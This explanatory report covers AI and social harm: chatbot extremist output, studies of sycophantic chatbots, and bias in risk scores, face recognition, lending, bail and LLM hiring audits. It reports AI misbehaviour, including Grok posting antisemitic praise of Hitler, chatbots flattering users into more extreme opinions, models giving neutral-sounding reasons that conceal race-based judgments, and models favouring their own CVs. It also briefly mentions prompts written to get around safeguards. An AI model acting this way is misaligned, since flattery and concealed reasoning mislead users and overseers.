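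These are very few cases for products with hundreds of millions of users, and not all of them involve an extremist ideology. A longer list won't prove much by itself because, as with suicides, many attackers would have used a chatbot even if it had no effect on them. Evidence of an effect would have to come from the transcripts, such as a plan that first appeared in the chatbot's replies or technical help that the person had failed to find elsewhere.

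### Propaganda and extremist output

Extremist groups use generative AI mostly to make propaganda more cheaply. By late 2023, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps platforms remove terrorist material, had collected more than 5,000 AI-generated items from terrorist and extremist channels, a small number compared with what these groups produce by other means. In 2024, supporters of Islamic State published news bulletins read by AI-generated presenters, and neo-Nazis circulated Hitler's speeches in English, read by an AI imitation of his voice. Translation may be the most useful application, because it lets a small group reach people whose language none of its members speaks. But as with election fakes, making the material is easier than getting people to watch it, and nobody has measured how many recruits it has attracted.

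Researchers have also tested whether language models will write extremist material on request. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) found that GPT-3 would imitate a conspiracy theorist or a white supremacist after seeing a few examples. For *Generating Terror*, Weimann and colleagues (2024) tried 2,250 times to get extremist or terrorist content from five chatbots, and succeeded about half the time. All of these models are now obsolete. The 2,250 attempts also included prompts written to get around safeguards, so the success rate is weak evidence of what ordinary users see.

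Chatbots occasionally produce extremist material without being tricked into it. In July 2025, after a change to its instructions, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic comments on X for several hours before its maker, xAI, intervened. The posts could have exposed millions of people to extremist material, but there is no evidence that they converted anyone.

A chatbot that flatters its users may affect more people than one that praises Hitler. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics such as gun control and abortion with chatbots. Short conversations with a chatbot that agreed with them made people's opinions more extreme and made them more certain of those opinions. A chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect, much as GPT-4 Turbo weakened belief in conspiracy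 theories in the debunking experiments. Participants preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. The experiments covered ordinary political topics and measured opinions straight after the conversation, so they are evidence about polarisation, not violence. They do suggest that a chatbot could create a filter bubble without a recommender system, because the user chooses the subject and the chatbot agrees.

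## Do scoring and recognition systems discriminate?

Courts, banks and welfare offices use scoring systems to help make decisions about people, and police use recognition systems to help decide whom to question. Several of these systems have clearly given worse results for some groups than for others. It is harder to tell whether they discriminate more than officials do on their own.

### What the law tests

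Unequal treatment means deciding differently about someone because of a characteristic such as race or sex, for example by taking points off women's credit scores. Unequal outcome means that a rule applied to everyone has worse results for some group. A bank that rejects all part-time workers will turn away more women than men, even if nobody at the bank considered the applicants' sex.

American law distinguishes unequal treatment (disparate treatment) from unequal outcomes (disparate impact), and British and European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Unequal treatment by race or sex is usually illegal in employment, housing and credit. An unequal outcome may be legal if the organisation can show that its rule serves a legitimate purpose and that no less harmful rule would serve it. A gap in outcomes between groups can therefore be grounds for a legal case,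 but it is rarely enough to decide one.

The US Constitution generally prohibits only intentional discrimination by the government, so it is hard to challenge a court's risk score for unequal results alone. In April 2025, President Trump also told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the rules on disparate impact. British public bodies, by contrast, must consider equality before they act. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not met this duty, Computer Weekly reports. The claimant didn't have to prove that the software was biased.

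### How bias gets in

Deleting race from the data doesn't prevent discrimination, because other details, such as a postcode, can reveal much the same information.

The data these systems learn from may record past decisions instead of facts. A system trained on arrest records learns partly where police patrol. Suppose two groups use drugs at the same rate but police search one of them twice as often. That group will have about twice as many drug arrests, and the system will score its members as riskier.

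Developers may also choose a poor measure, such as using the cost of a patient's care to estimate how ill the patient is, or the data may contain too few examples of some groups. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives the extreme example of a system whose training photographs include only one Black person. The system would probably associate dark skin with that person and be poor at telling other Black people apart.

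Collecting more data helps only with a shortage of examples. If the data consists of prejudiced decisions, more of it will make the system better at imitating them.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a scoring system that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In May 2016, ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. The table counts a medium or high score as a flag.

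| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Share not flagged among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a flag indicated much the same risk for both races, but declined to share its calculations (Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*). Both claims are consistent with the table.

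To see how, suppose that a system works equally well for two groups in the sense that, in each group, 60% of the people it flags reoffend and it flags 60% of those who reoffend. In a group of 1,000 people, half of whom reoffend, it flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders. Those 300 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people. The other 200 are among the 500 people who don't reoffend, so its false positive rate is 40%.

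In another group of 1,000, only a fifth reoffend. The system flags 120 of the 200 reoffenders and, by the same reasoning, 200 people in total. It wrongly flags 80 of the 800 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 10%.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend (the base rate), PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and TPR is the share of reoffenders whom the system flags. Flagged reoffenders make up p × TPR of the group, and dividing by PPV gives the share of the group that is flagged. Subtracting the flagged reoffenders leaves p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV, the share flagged wrongly. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share who don't reoffend, gives the formula for the false positive rate.

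If two groups have the same positive predictive value and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system never flags anyone wrongly or never catches anyone. In Broward County, the difference in base rates alone would have raised the false positive rate from 23% to 38%. The rest of the gap arose because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders.

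Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Unless every group reoffends at the same rate or the predictions are perfect, a risk score can't meet three conditions at once: a given score implies the same chance of reoffending in every group, people who reoffend have the same average score in every group, and people who don't reoffend have the same average score in every group.

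A court could set a stricter cut-off for the group with the higher base rate. In the example, cutting that group's false positive rate from 40% to 10% while keeping PPV at 60% would mean flagging only 15% of its reoffenders. A stricter cut-off would usually raise PPV, so at a 10% false positive rate the system would flag more than 15% of them, but flagged defendants in the two groups would then have different chances of reoffending. If the groups were races, the court would also be treating defendants differently by race.

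Mathematics can't settle which measure should be equal. A defendant who isn't going to reoffend has good reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge needs to know what a score means. ProPublica's figures also count new charges rather than crimes committed. If police are more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, some white defendants counted as not reoffending did reoffend, and the real difference in base rates is smaller than the recorded one.

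COMPAS is not very accurate for either race. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) found that its predictions of violent reoffending were right only 20% of the time. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) gave short descriptions of the Broward defendants to people recruited online, who predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did.

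### Health costs in place of health

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial system that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. They found that, unlike COMPAS, it had a single flaw whose repair would have satisfied everyone. At one hospital, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically.

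Black patients at that cut-off had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. The system predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and care for Black patients cost less than care for equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to it. A simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

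The system didn't use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so an audit that compared its predictions with actual costs would have found little wrong. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to make the system predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84% (Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*). The study doesn't show how many patients became sicker because they missed out on help, but it is among the clearest demonstrations of discrimination by a scoring system in real use.

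### Welfare fraud in the Netherlands

From around 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, many from immigrant families, of cheating on childcare benefits. It often demanded that they repay everything they had received, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

An algorithm played only a part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, though people often describe it as the cause. From 2013, the tax authority used a scoring system to choose applications for officials to check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection regulator found in 2020 that this was discriminatory. But the system only selected cases. Officials also singled out people by nationality themselves, and they investigated all the customers of certain childcare agencies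 at once.

The ruinous debts came from the authority's interpretation of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. A parent who couldn't account for a small part of the childcare costs could lose the entire benefit. If the rule had been milder, the biased selection would still have led to more checks on immigrants, but the debts would have been far smaller. With an unbiased score, the authority would still have ruined families, though not the same ones. It is unclear how many of the victims the scoring system selected.

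Rotterdam used another system to score people on welfare for their risk of fraud. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes describe in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* how its biases fell most heavily on migrant mothers in deprived areas. The city told Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, that it had never tested whether the system flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

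Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a system that used 15 pieces of information to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city chose a model whose workings people could inspect, and consulted academics and a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. An early version wrongly flagged too many migrants, so the developers changed how much each past case counted in training, which largely removed the bias in tests.

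In 2023, the city tried Smart Check on real applications, and new biases appeared, including one against women. This may have happened because the new applicants differed from those in the training data, so a correction that suited the earlier cases no longer worked. Smart Check was also no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city abandoned it and went back to relying on caseworkers, who may be biased too.

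### Face recognition since Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known study of bias in face analysis, tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's sex, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. These figures don't show how often police software identifies the wrong person, because matching a face to a name is a different task.

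NIST, the American standards agency, tests face recognition systems. These systems can fail to match two photographs of the same person, or falsely match photographs of different people. Rates of failed matches vary fairly little between groups, and the failures often result from poor lighting. False match rates vary much more, even with good photographs, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* names a shortage of some groups in training data as one possible cause.

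Face recognition has become much more accurate, but the relative gaps between groups remain. The Federation of American Scientists calculates from NIST's data that, among the ten best systems, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. When error rates are tiny, these ratios may not matter for unlocking a phone, but they matter more for police searches, where poor photographs make every kind of error more common.

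Police usually compare one face with a whole database, which gives the software many chances to be wrong. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives an example where false alarms were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. But the test database contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women. If errors rise in proportion to the number of similar faces, adjusting for this reduces the gap to about 60 times. In another example, no group of women had more than three times the Eastern European rate, so large gaps are not inevitable.

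### The British police database

British police run about 25,000 searches a month on a national database of some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the search software with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. The software scores how similar two faces are, and the score must reach a set threshold to count as a match.

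| Threshold | Correct matches found | False positive rate, white | False positive rate, Asian | False positive rate, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate of false matches was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The 0.04% rate for white people seems to come from a single false match, so the exact ratio between the groups is unreliable, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

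How often a group appears among the wrong matches depends on whom police search for as well as on the software's errors, because a false match usually points to someone of the same ethnicity as the person sought. The laboratory estimated that if searches reflected the ethnic mix of arrests, Black people would make up 25% of the wrong top matches at a threshold of 0.70, although they made up about 10% of those arrests. If searches were split evenly between the ethnic groups and sexes in the test, their share would be 49%.

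Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the score required for a match. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later. Many of the lost matches may have been wrong, but a correct match can also score low if the image is blurred, and nobody has published how many of the lost matches were correct.

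The police were using an old version of the software, and the manufacturer's newer versions have smaller gaps between groups (Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has also bought a replacement from another company. In the laboratory's tests, the replacement had settings at which it was accurate and showed no significant differences between groups.

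Cameras that scan passers-by can have a different bias. In Essex, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police cameras. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system correctly identified about half of the people on its watchlist, and was significantly more likely to identify those who were Black. This higher accuracy for Black people is still unequal if white suspects are more likely to walk past unnoticed. The system misidentified only six people, but four of them were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If race had no effect on misidentification, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time.

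Police officers can create an ethnic disparity through their choice of whom to scan, before the software is used. In 2025, South Wales Police officers used a phone app to scan the faces of 271 people they had picked out. Of these, 24% belonged to ethnic minorities, compared with 7% of the local population and 11% of people arrested (Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026)).

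### Wrongful arrests

By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States in which face recognition had misidentified the person arrested. Most of those arrested were Black. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail over an assault he hadn't committed. Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant.

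Nine is a minimum, because a suspect may never learn that police used the software. It also can't be turned into an error rate. New York's police made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in their first five years of using it, and nobody has checked how many were mistakes.

In these cases, police made the software's error much worse. The software had matched Gatlin to a grainy image of a partly hidden face, and officers arrested him without corroborating evidence. Asking a witness to pick the match from a set of photographs is a poor check, because the software is designed to search millions of faces for someone who looks like the culprit, and the witness may only be confirming the resemblance. In Jacksonville, Florida, police treated possible matches as sufficient grounds for arrest when they should have treated them as leads (McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police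 show how not to use facial recognition*).

British rules also treat a match as a lead that needs further evidence. But in November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators didn't know this, and that in a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on matches (Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026)). Such a mistake led police to hold Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for nearly ten hours over a burglary 100 miles away, after the software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage (Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*).

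Better procedure would prevent many wrongful arrests even if the software stayed the same, but people whom the software wrongly matches more often would still face more questioning. The British government announced plans in November 2026 for new legislation and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

### Lenders

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that he had received 20 times his wife's credit limit on Apple's new credit card, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar gap. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination by sex. Men and women with similar credit histories had generally received similar terms. Spouses who share money can still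 have very different credit histories, for example if only one has loans in their own name.

The investigation found no violation of the law, but that does not show that men and women had equal outcomes. If women have less credit history because their husbands took out the loans, a lender that treats applicants with similar histories alike will still produce unequal outcomes. The regulator also criticised Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, for explaining its decisions badly.

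Studies of mortgages suggest that algorithms discriminate no more than loan officers, and sometimes less. A 2019 version of *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, found that American lenders charged Black and Hispanic borrowers more than white borrowers who posed the same risk. The gap was about 40% smaller at online lenders that relied on algorithms. In the version published in 2022, however, the gap was only sometimes smaller online for one major type of mortgage, and was similar at online and traditional lenders for the other.

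In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues found a clearer benefit. Banks making emergency loans to American businesses during the pandemic lent more to Black-owned firms after automating their procedures. The government guaranteed these loans, so the banks had little need to predict who would repay. The benefit came from taking people out of the process, and it might be smaller where a system also has to judge risk.

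More accurate predictions can help some groups more than others. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared older statistical models with machine learning on American mortgage data. Machine learning predicted default better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white and Asian borrowers to gain from the change.

### Judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) gives the most optimistic estimate for bail. The researchers trained a model on hundreds of thousands of New York City cases in which judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. They estimated that following the model could have reduced failures to appear in court by up to 25% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 42% without more failures to appear. It could have done so while jailing a smaller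 share of Black and Hispanic defendants.

Such estimates are difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers dealt with this by comparing strict and lenient judges who had similar cases, but the result is still a simulation.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull measured discrimination by New York's judges in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022). They found that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants remained when they compared people with the same risk of misconduct before trial. They applied a similar method to an algorithm trained on New York data that excluded race, and found that it also recommended releasing white defendants more often than Black defendants who posed the same risk. Replacing biased judges with such an algorithm might reduce discrimination but would not end it.

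Courts give risk scores to judges, who can ignore them. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges released somewhat more people at first but drifted back towards their old habits. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants, largely because judges in mostly white rural counties changed their decisions more than judges elsewhere. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation of leniency for Black moderate-risk defendants than for white ones. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw the score in some cases and not in others, found little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

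## Do language models discriminate when they judge people?

The developers of a conventional scoring system choose its inputs, so they can at least leave out race and sex. A language model reads a whole CV or case file and can infer both from a first name or a former college. Researchers have tested language models for discrimination mostly in hiring, where employers increasingly use them to sort applications.

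### The standard test

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them made-up applications that are equally good but carry names suggesting different races or sexes. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost. Men and women heard back about equally often on average, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

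Researchers can audit language models in the same way, and much more cheaply. But a name suggests education, income and citizenship as well as race and sex, as *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) points out. A model that marks down a name may therefore be reacting to class. Names also suggest age, because they go in and out of fashion.

The prompts are often unrealistic too. Many audits show the model a short profile and ask for a yes or no, whereas an employer might add a description of the company and say that it can interview only one applicant in ten. A model that can't tell a good CV from a bad one may also pass the test, since choosing at random treats everyone equally. Comparing names only with each other can also miss part of the effect. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included CVs with no name, and found that some models scored named CVs lower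 than nameless ones and others scored them higher.

### Audits that disagree about direction

The audit that attracted the most attention, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), tested three embedding models. These models turn text into numbers so that software can rank CVs by how closely they match a job description. They significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and female-associated names in 11.1%. These are percentages of statistical tests rather than applicants, so they show how consistent the bias was but not how large.

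Other audits found that models favoured women. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), OpenAI's GPT gave scores from 0 to 100 to CVs with randomly assigned names. According to Keita and colleagues' summary of the published results, which cover about 361,000 CVs, women scored higher than men, but Black men scored lower. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) had 22 models choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. They chose the woman about 57% of the time. They also chose whichever CV came first more than 60% of the time, so the order mattered more than the candidate's sex.

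Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the audit closest to the experiments on employers, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* They gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the candidate had a Black or white name, matched the profiles to real job advertisements, and asked whether to call each candidate. They repeated the test on 13 of the models with profiles that differed by sex instead of race. The table shows some of the results in percentage points. A negative number means the model favoured Black or female candidates.

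| Model | Advantage of white names | Advantage of male names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.1 | 0.1 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured white or male candidates. The others, all from 2024 or later, either had no significant gap or favoured Black or female candidates, by up to 3.0 points for race and 5.8 for sex. Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' efforts to make models less prejudiced first overshot and then settled closer to neutral. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, and a GPT model of similar age had favoured women in the earlier scoring audit. They also tested mostly small or cheap versions, none newer than April 2026.

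Most of these gaps are similar to or smaller than the one Kline and colleagues found among employers. The comparison is rough because a 2-percentage-point gap matters much more when 8% of applicants get a call than when 80% do.

### Why the same model can give different results

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that bias in how language models judge job candidates depends heavily on the context in the prompt. With simple prompts that included a warning against bias, the models treated Black and white candidates almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. An employer who tested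 a model with a simple prompt and then used it with a detailed one could therefore miss a large bias.

Removing the names didn't solve the problem, because the models also responded to a line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college instead of a mostly white one. When asked for reasons, the models gave neutral-sounding ones that didn't mention race. Editing the models' internal activity worked better. After the researchers found and neutralised the patterns that represented race and sex, the gaps were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5.

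The results also depend on the task. Keita and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and asked five models, including GPT-4o mini, to estimate each candidate's salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by between 1.0% and 2.8%. Part of the gap came from wording, because the researchers had described the men with words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic". When they gave both sexes the same description on 300 of the CVs, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert.

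These results may be consistent with the audits in which models preferred to interview women. A salary estimate is partly a forecast, and men earn more on average, so a model could give men higher figures because it has learned a real pay gap. An employer that used those figures to set pay would help preserve the gap.

The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how models respond. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job seekers of different races and sexes. When the advertisement contained subtly exclusionary language, the models expressed the least interest in the job when playing Black job seekers, while the job seeker's sex made hardly any difference.

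### Dialect, age and medical files

A model that treats a Black-sounding name fairly may still judge people by their dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. The texts never mentioned race. The models matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, convicted 69% of them, compared with 62% of standard American English speakers. When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the models' associations were much more positive. Training on human feedback had made models better at avoiding open prejudice without removing their prejudice against the dialect.

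Real courts don't decide murder cases from a few lines of text, so the conviction rates are weak evidence of how the models would affect them. Dialect also signals class and education, although the study's checks suggest that the models weren't simply reacting to any nonstandard English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found a similar prejudice. However, in its tests, explicitly labelling someone as a dialect speaker produced more bias than the dialect itself, the opposite of what the American study would suggest.

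Evidence on age is also mixed. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models choose between two job candidates, with age signalled by graduation year. They compared each model with its base version, which has not had the training that turns it into an assistant. That training made models about 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose a candidate over 45. For one model, the researchers traced the change to the stage when it was trained on example answers, which also most improved its ability to recognise suitable candidates. By contrast, in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that ChatGPT gave its highest ratings to older men. It also described women as younger and less experienced when it wrote CVs for them.

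In medicine, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and changed only the description of the patient (*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*). For some groups of LGBTQ+ patients, the models recommended mental health assessments far more often than doctors considered necessary. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. The descriptions stated each patient's group explicitly, which avoids the ambiguity of signaling it through names. But the study tested the models' advice without a doctor to accept or reject it.

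### CVs written by AI

Language models used as recruiters also favour CVs they wrote themselves. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found this preference even after allowing for the quality of the content, and it was stronger in larger models. In the paper's simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who had written their own CVs.

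Writing your own CV isn't a protected characteristic, so this preference is not discrimination in the legal sense unless it disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, as it could if older applicants used chatbots less. If nearly everyone used a chatbot, the advantage would go to applicants who happened to choose the same model as the employer.

### AI interviewers

Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran the best experiment on real applicants, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The main comparison randomly assigned 53,660 applications to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire.

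The AI interviews led to job offers for 9.73% of applicants, compared with 8.70% for interviews by people. Applicants in the AI group were also 17% more likely to get a job and still be in it a month later. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report that those hired from the AI group were no less productive. In a survey, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI reported discrimination based on their sex, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by people. In a third group, whose members could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI.

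The experiment supports using AI to ask the questions, but it doesn't test whether AI judges the answers fairly. The survey recorded what applicants felt, which may differ from how recruiters treated them. Recruiters also scored their own interviews but only reviewed the AI's, so they may have been harsher on candidates they had met. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the company.

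### Do human reviewers correct the AI?

Having a person make the final decision, as employers often say they do, helps only if that person notices when the AI is biased. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for interview, some with recommendations from a simulated AI. According to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026), people without AI chose candidates of different races at equal rates, but people advised by a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

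The 90% figure is the highest rate. The participants also had no company to run and would never meet the people they chose. They may have been unusually careful about race because they knew researchers were watching, which would explain why they did better without AI than the employers in the field experiments. Still, the experiment is a good reason to doubt that human review by itself removes bias.

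On a real recruitment platform, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared lists of candidates that recruiters had found by hand with lists from an AI matching system. The recruiters' lists were fairer to both sexes, and fairer still when the recruiters had deliberated longer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies in which applicants thought better of an employer if a manager had reviewed the AI's rejection. However, a manager who copied the AI's decision would reassure applicants just as much without protecting them.

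### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American lawsuit on this subject is against Workday, whose software many large employers use to manage applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications through Workday's system. The radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that some of the rejections came within hours and that his CV named Morehouse College, a historically Black college. The judge rejected the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate, but let the claim that its tools had unequal results proceed.

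A hundred rejections can happen without discrimination. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, someone who applied 100 times would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offers. But the offer rate is far lower for popular jobs. If it were 2%, 13% of people who applied 100 times would get no offers. The quick rejections suggest automation, but a simple rule about qualifications could have produced them without AI.

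In May 2025, the court provisionally let people aged 40 or over join an age discrimination claim. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" for this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026, the judge also refused to dismiss claims under California law, according to Hoff's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* (2026). In September, the plaintiffs asked to represent a much larger class of applicants.

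Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's reply of 10 November. Workday argues that employers make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejection or silence at the 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features and at nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison is weak evidence that the features do no harm, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection have usually been rejected. Measuring an effect would require comparing success rates among all applicants.

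A hearing on both disputes is due on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. The audits of chatbots can't settle the question, because Workday's tools work differently. One of them extracts skills from an application and grades the match with the job from "strong" to "low", according to the court's 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

### Rejected everywhere by the same model

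Some critics argue that a widely used model could do more harm than prejudiced recruiters even if it were less biased on average. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, who was rejected repeatedly before learning that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition.

Suppose that a woman applies to ten employers, and that each has a recruiter who rejects 80% of people like her. If the recruiters decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is:

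0.8¹⁰ = 11%

Now suppose all ten employers use one model, which rejects only 75% of people like her but gives every employer the same result for the same applicant. The chance that all ten reject her is now 75%. People like her get more interviews on average, 2.5 each instead of 2, but a quarter of them get all ten interviews and the rest get none.

Real employers fall between these extremes. Recruiters often agree with each other, and one model may give different answers for different jobs. Also, a person with ten interviews can accept only one job, so some employers would have to go back to candidates they had rejected.

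*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real applications. It uses records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Its systems rejected 42% of applications on average. Among people who applied for ten positions, 1 in 25 were rejected every time, compared with the roughly 1 in 6,000 expected if every rejection were independent and equally likely.

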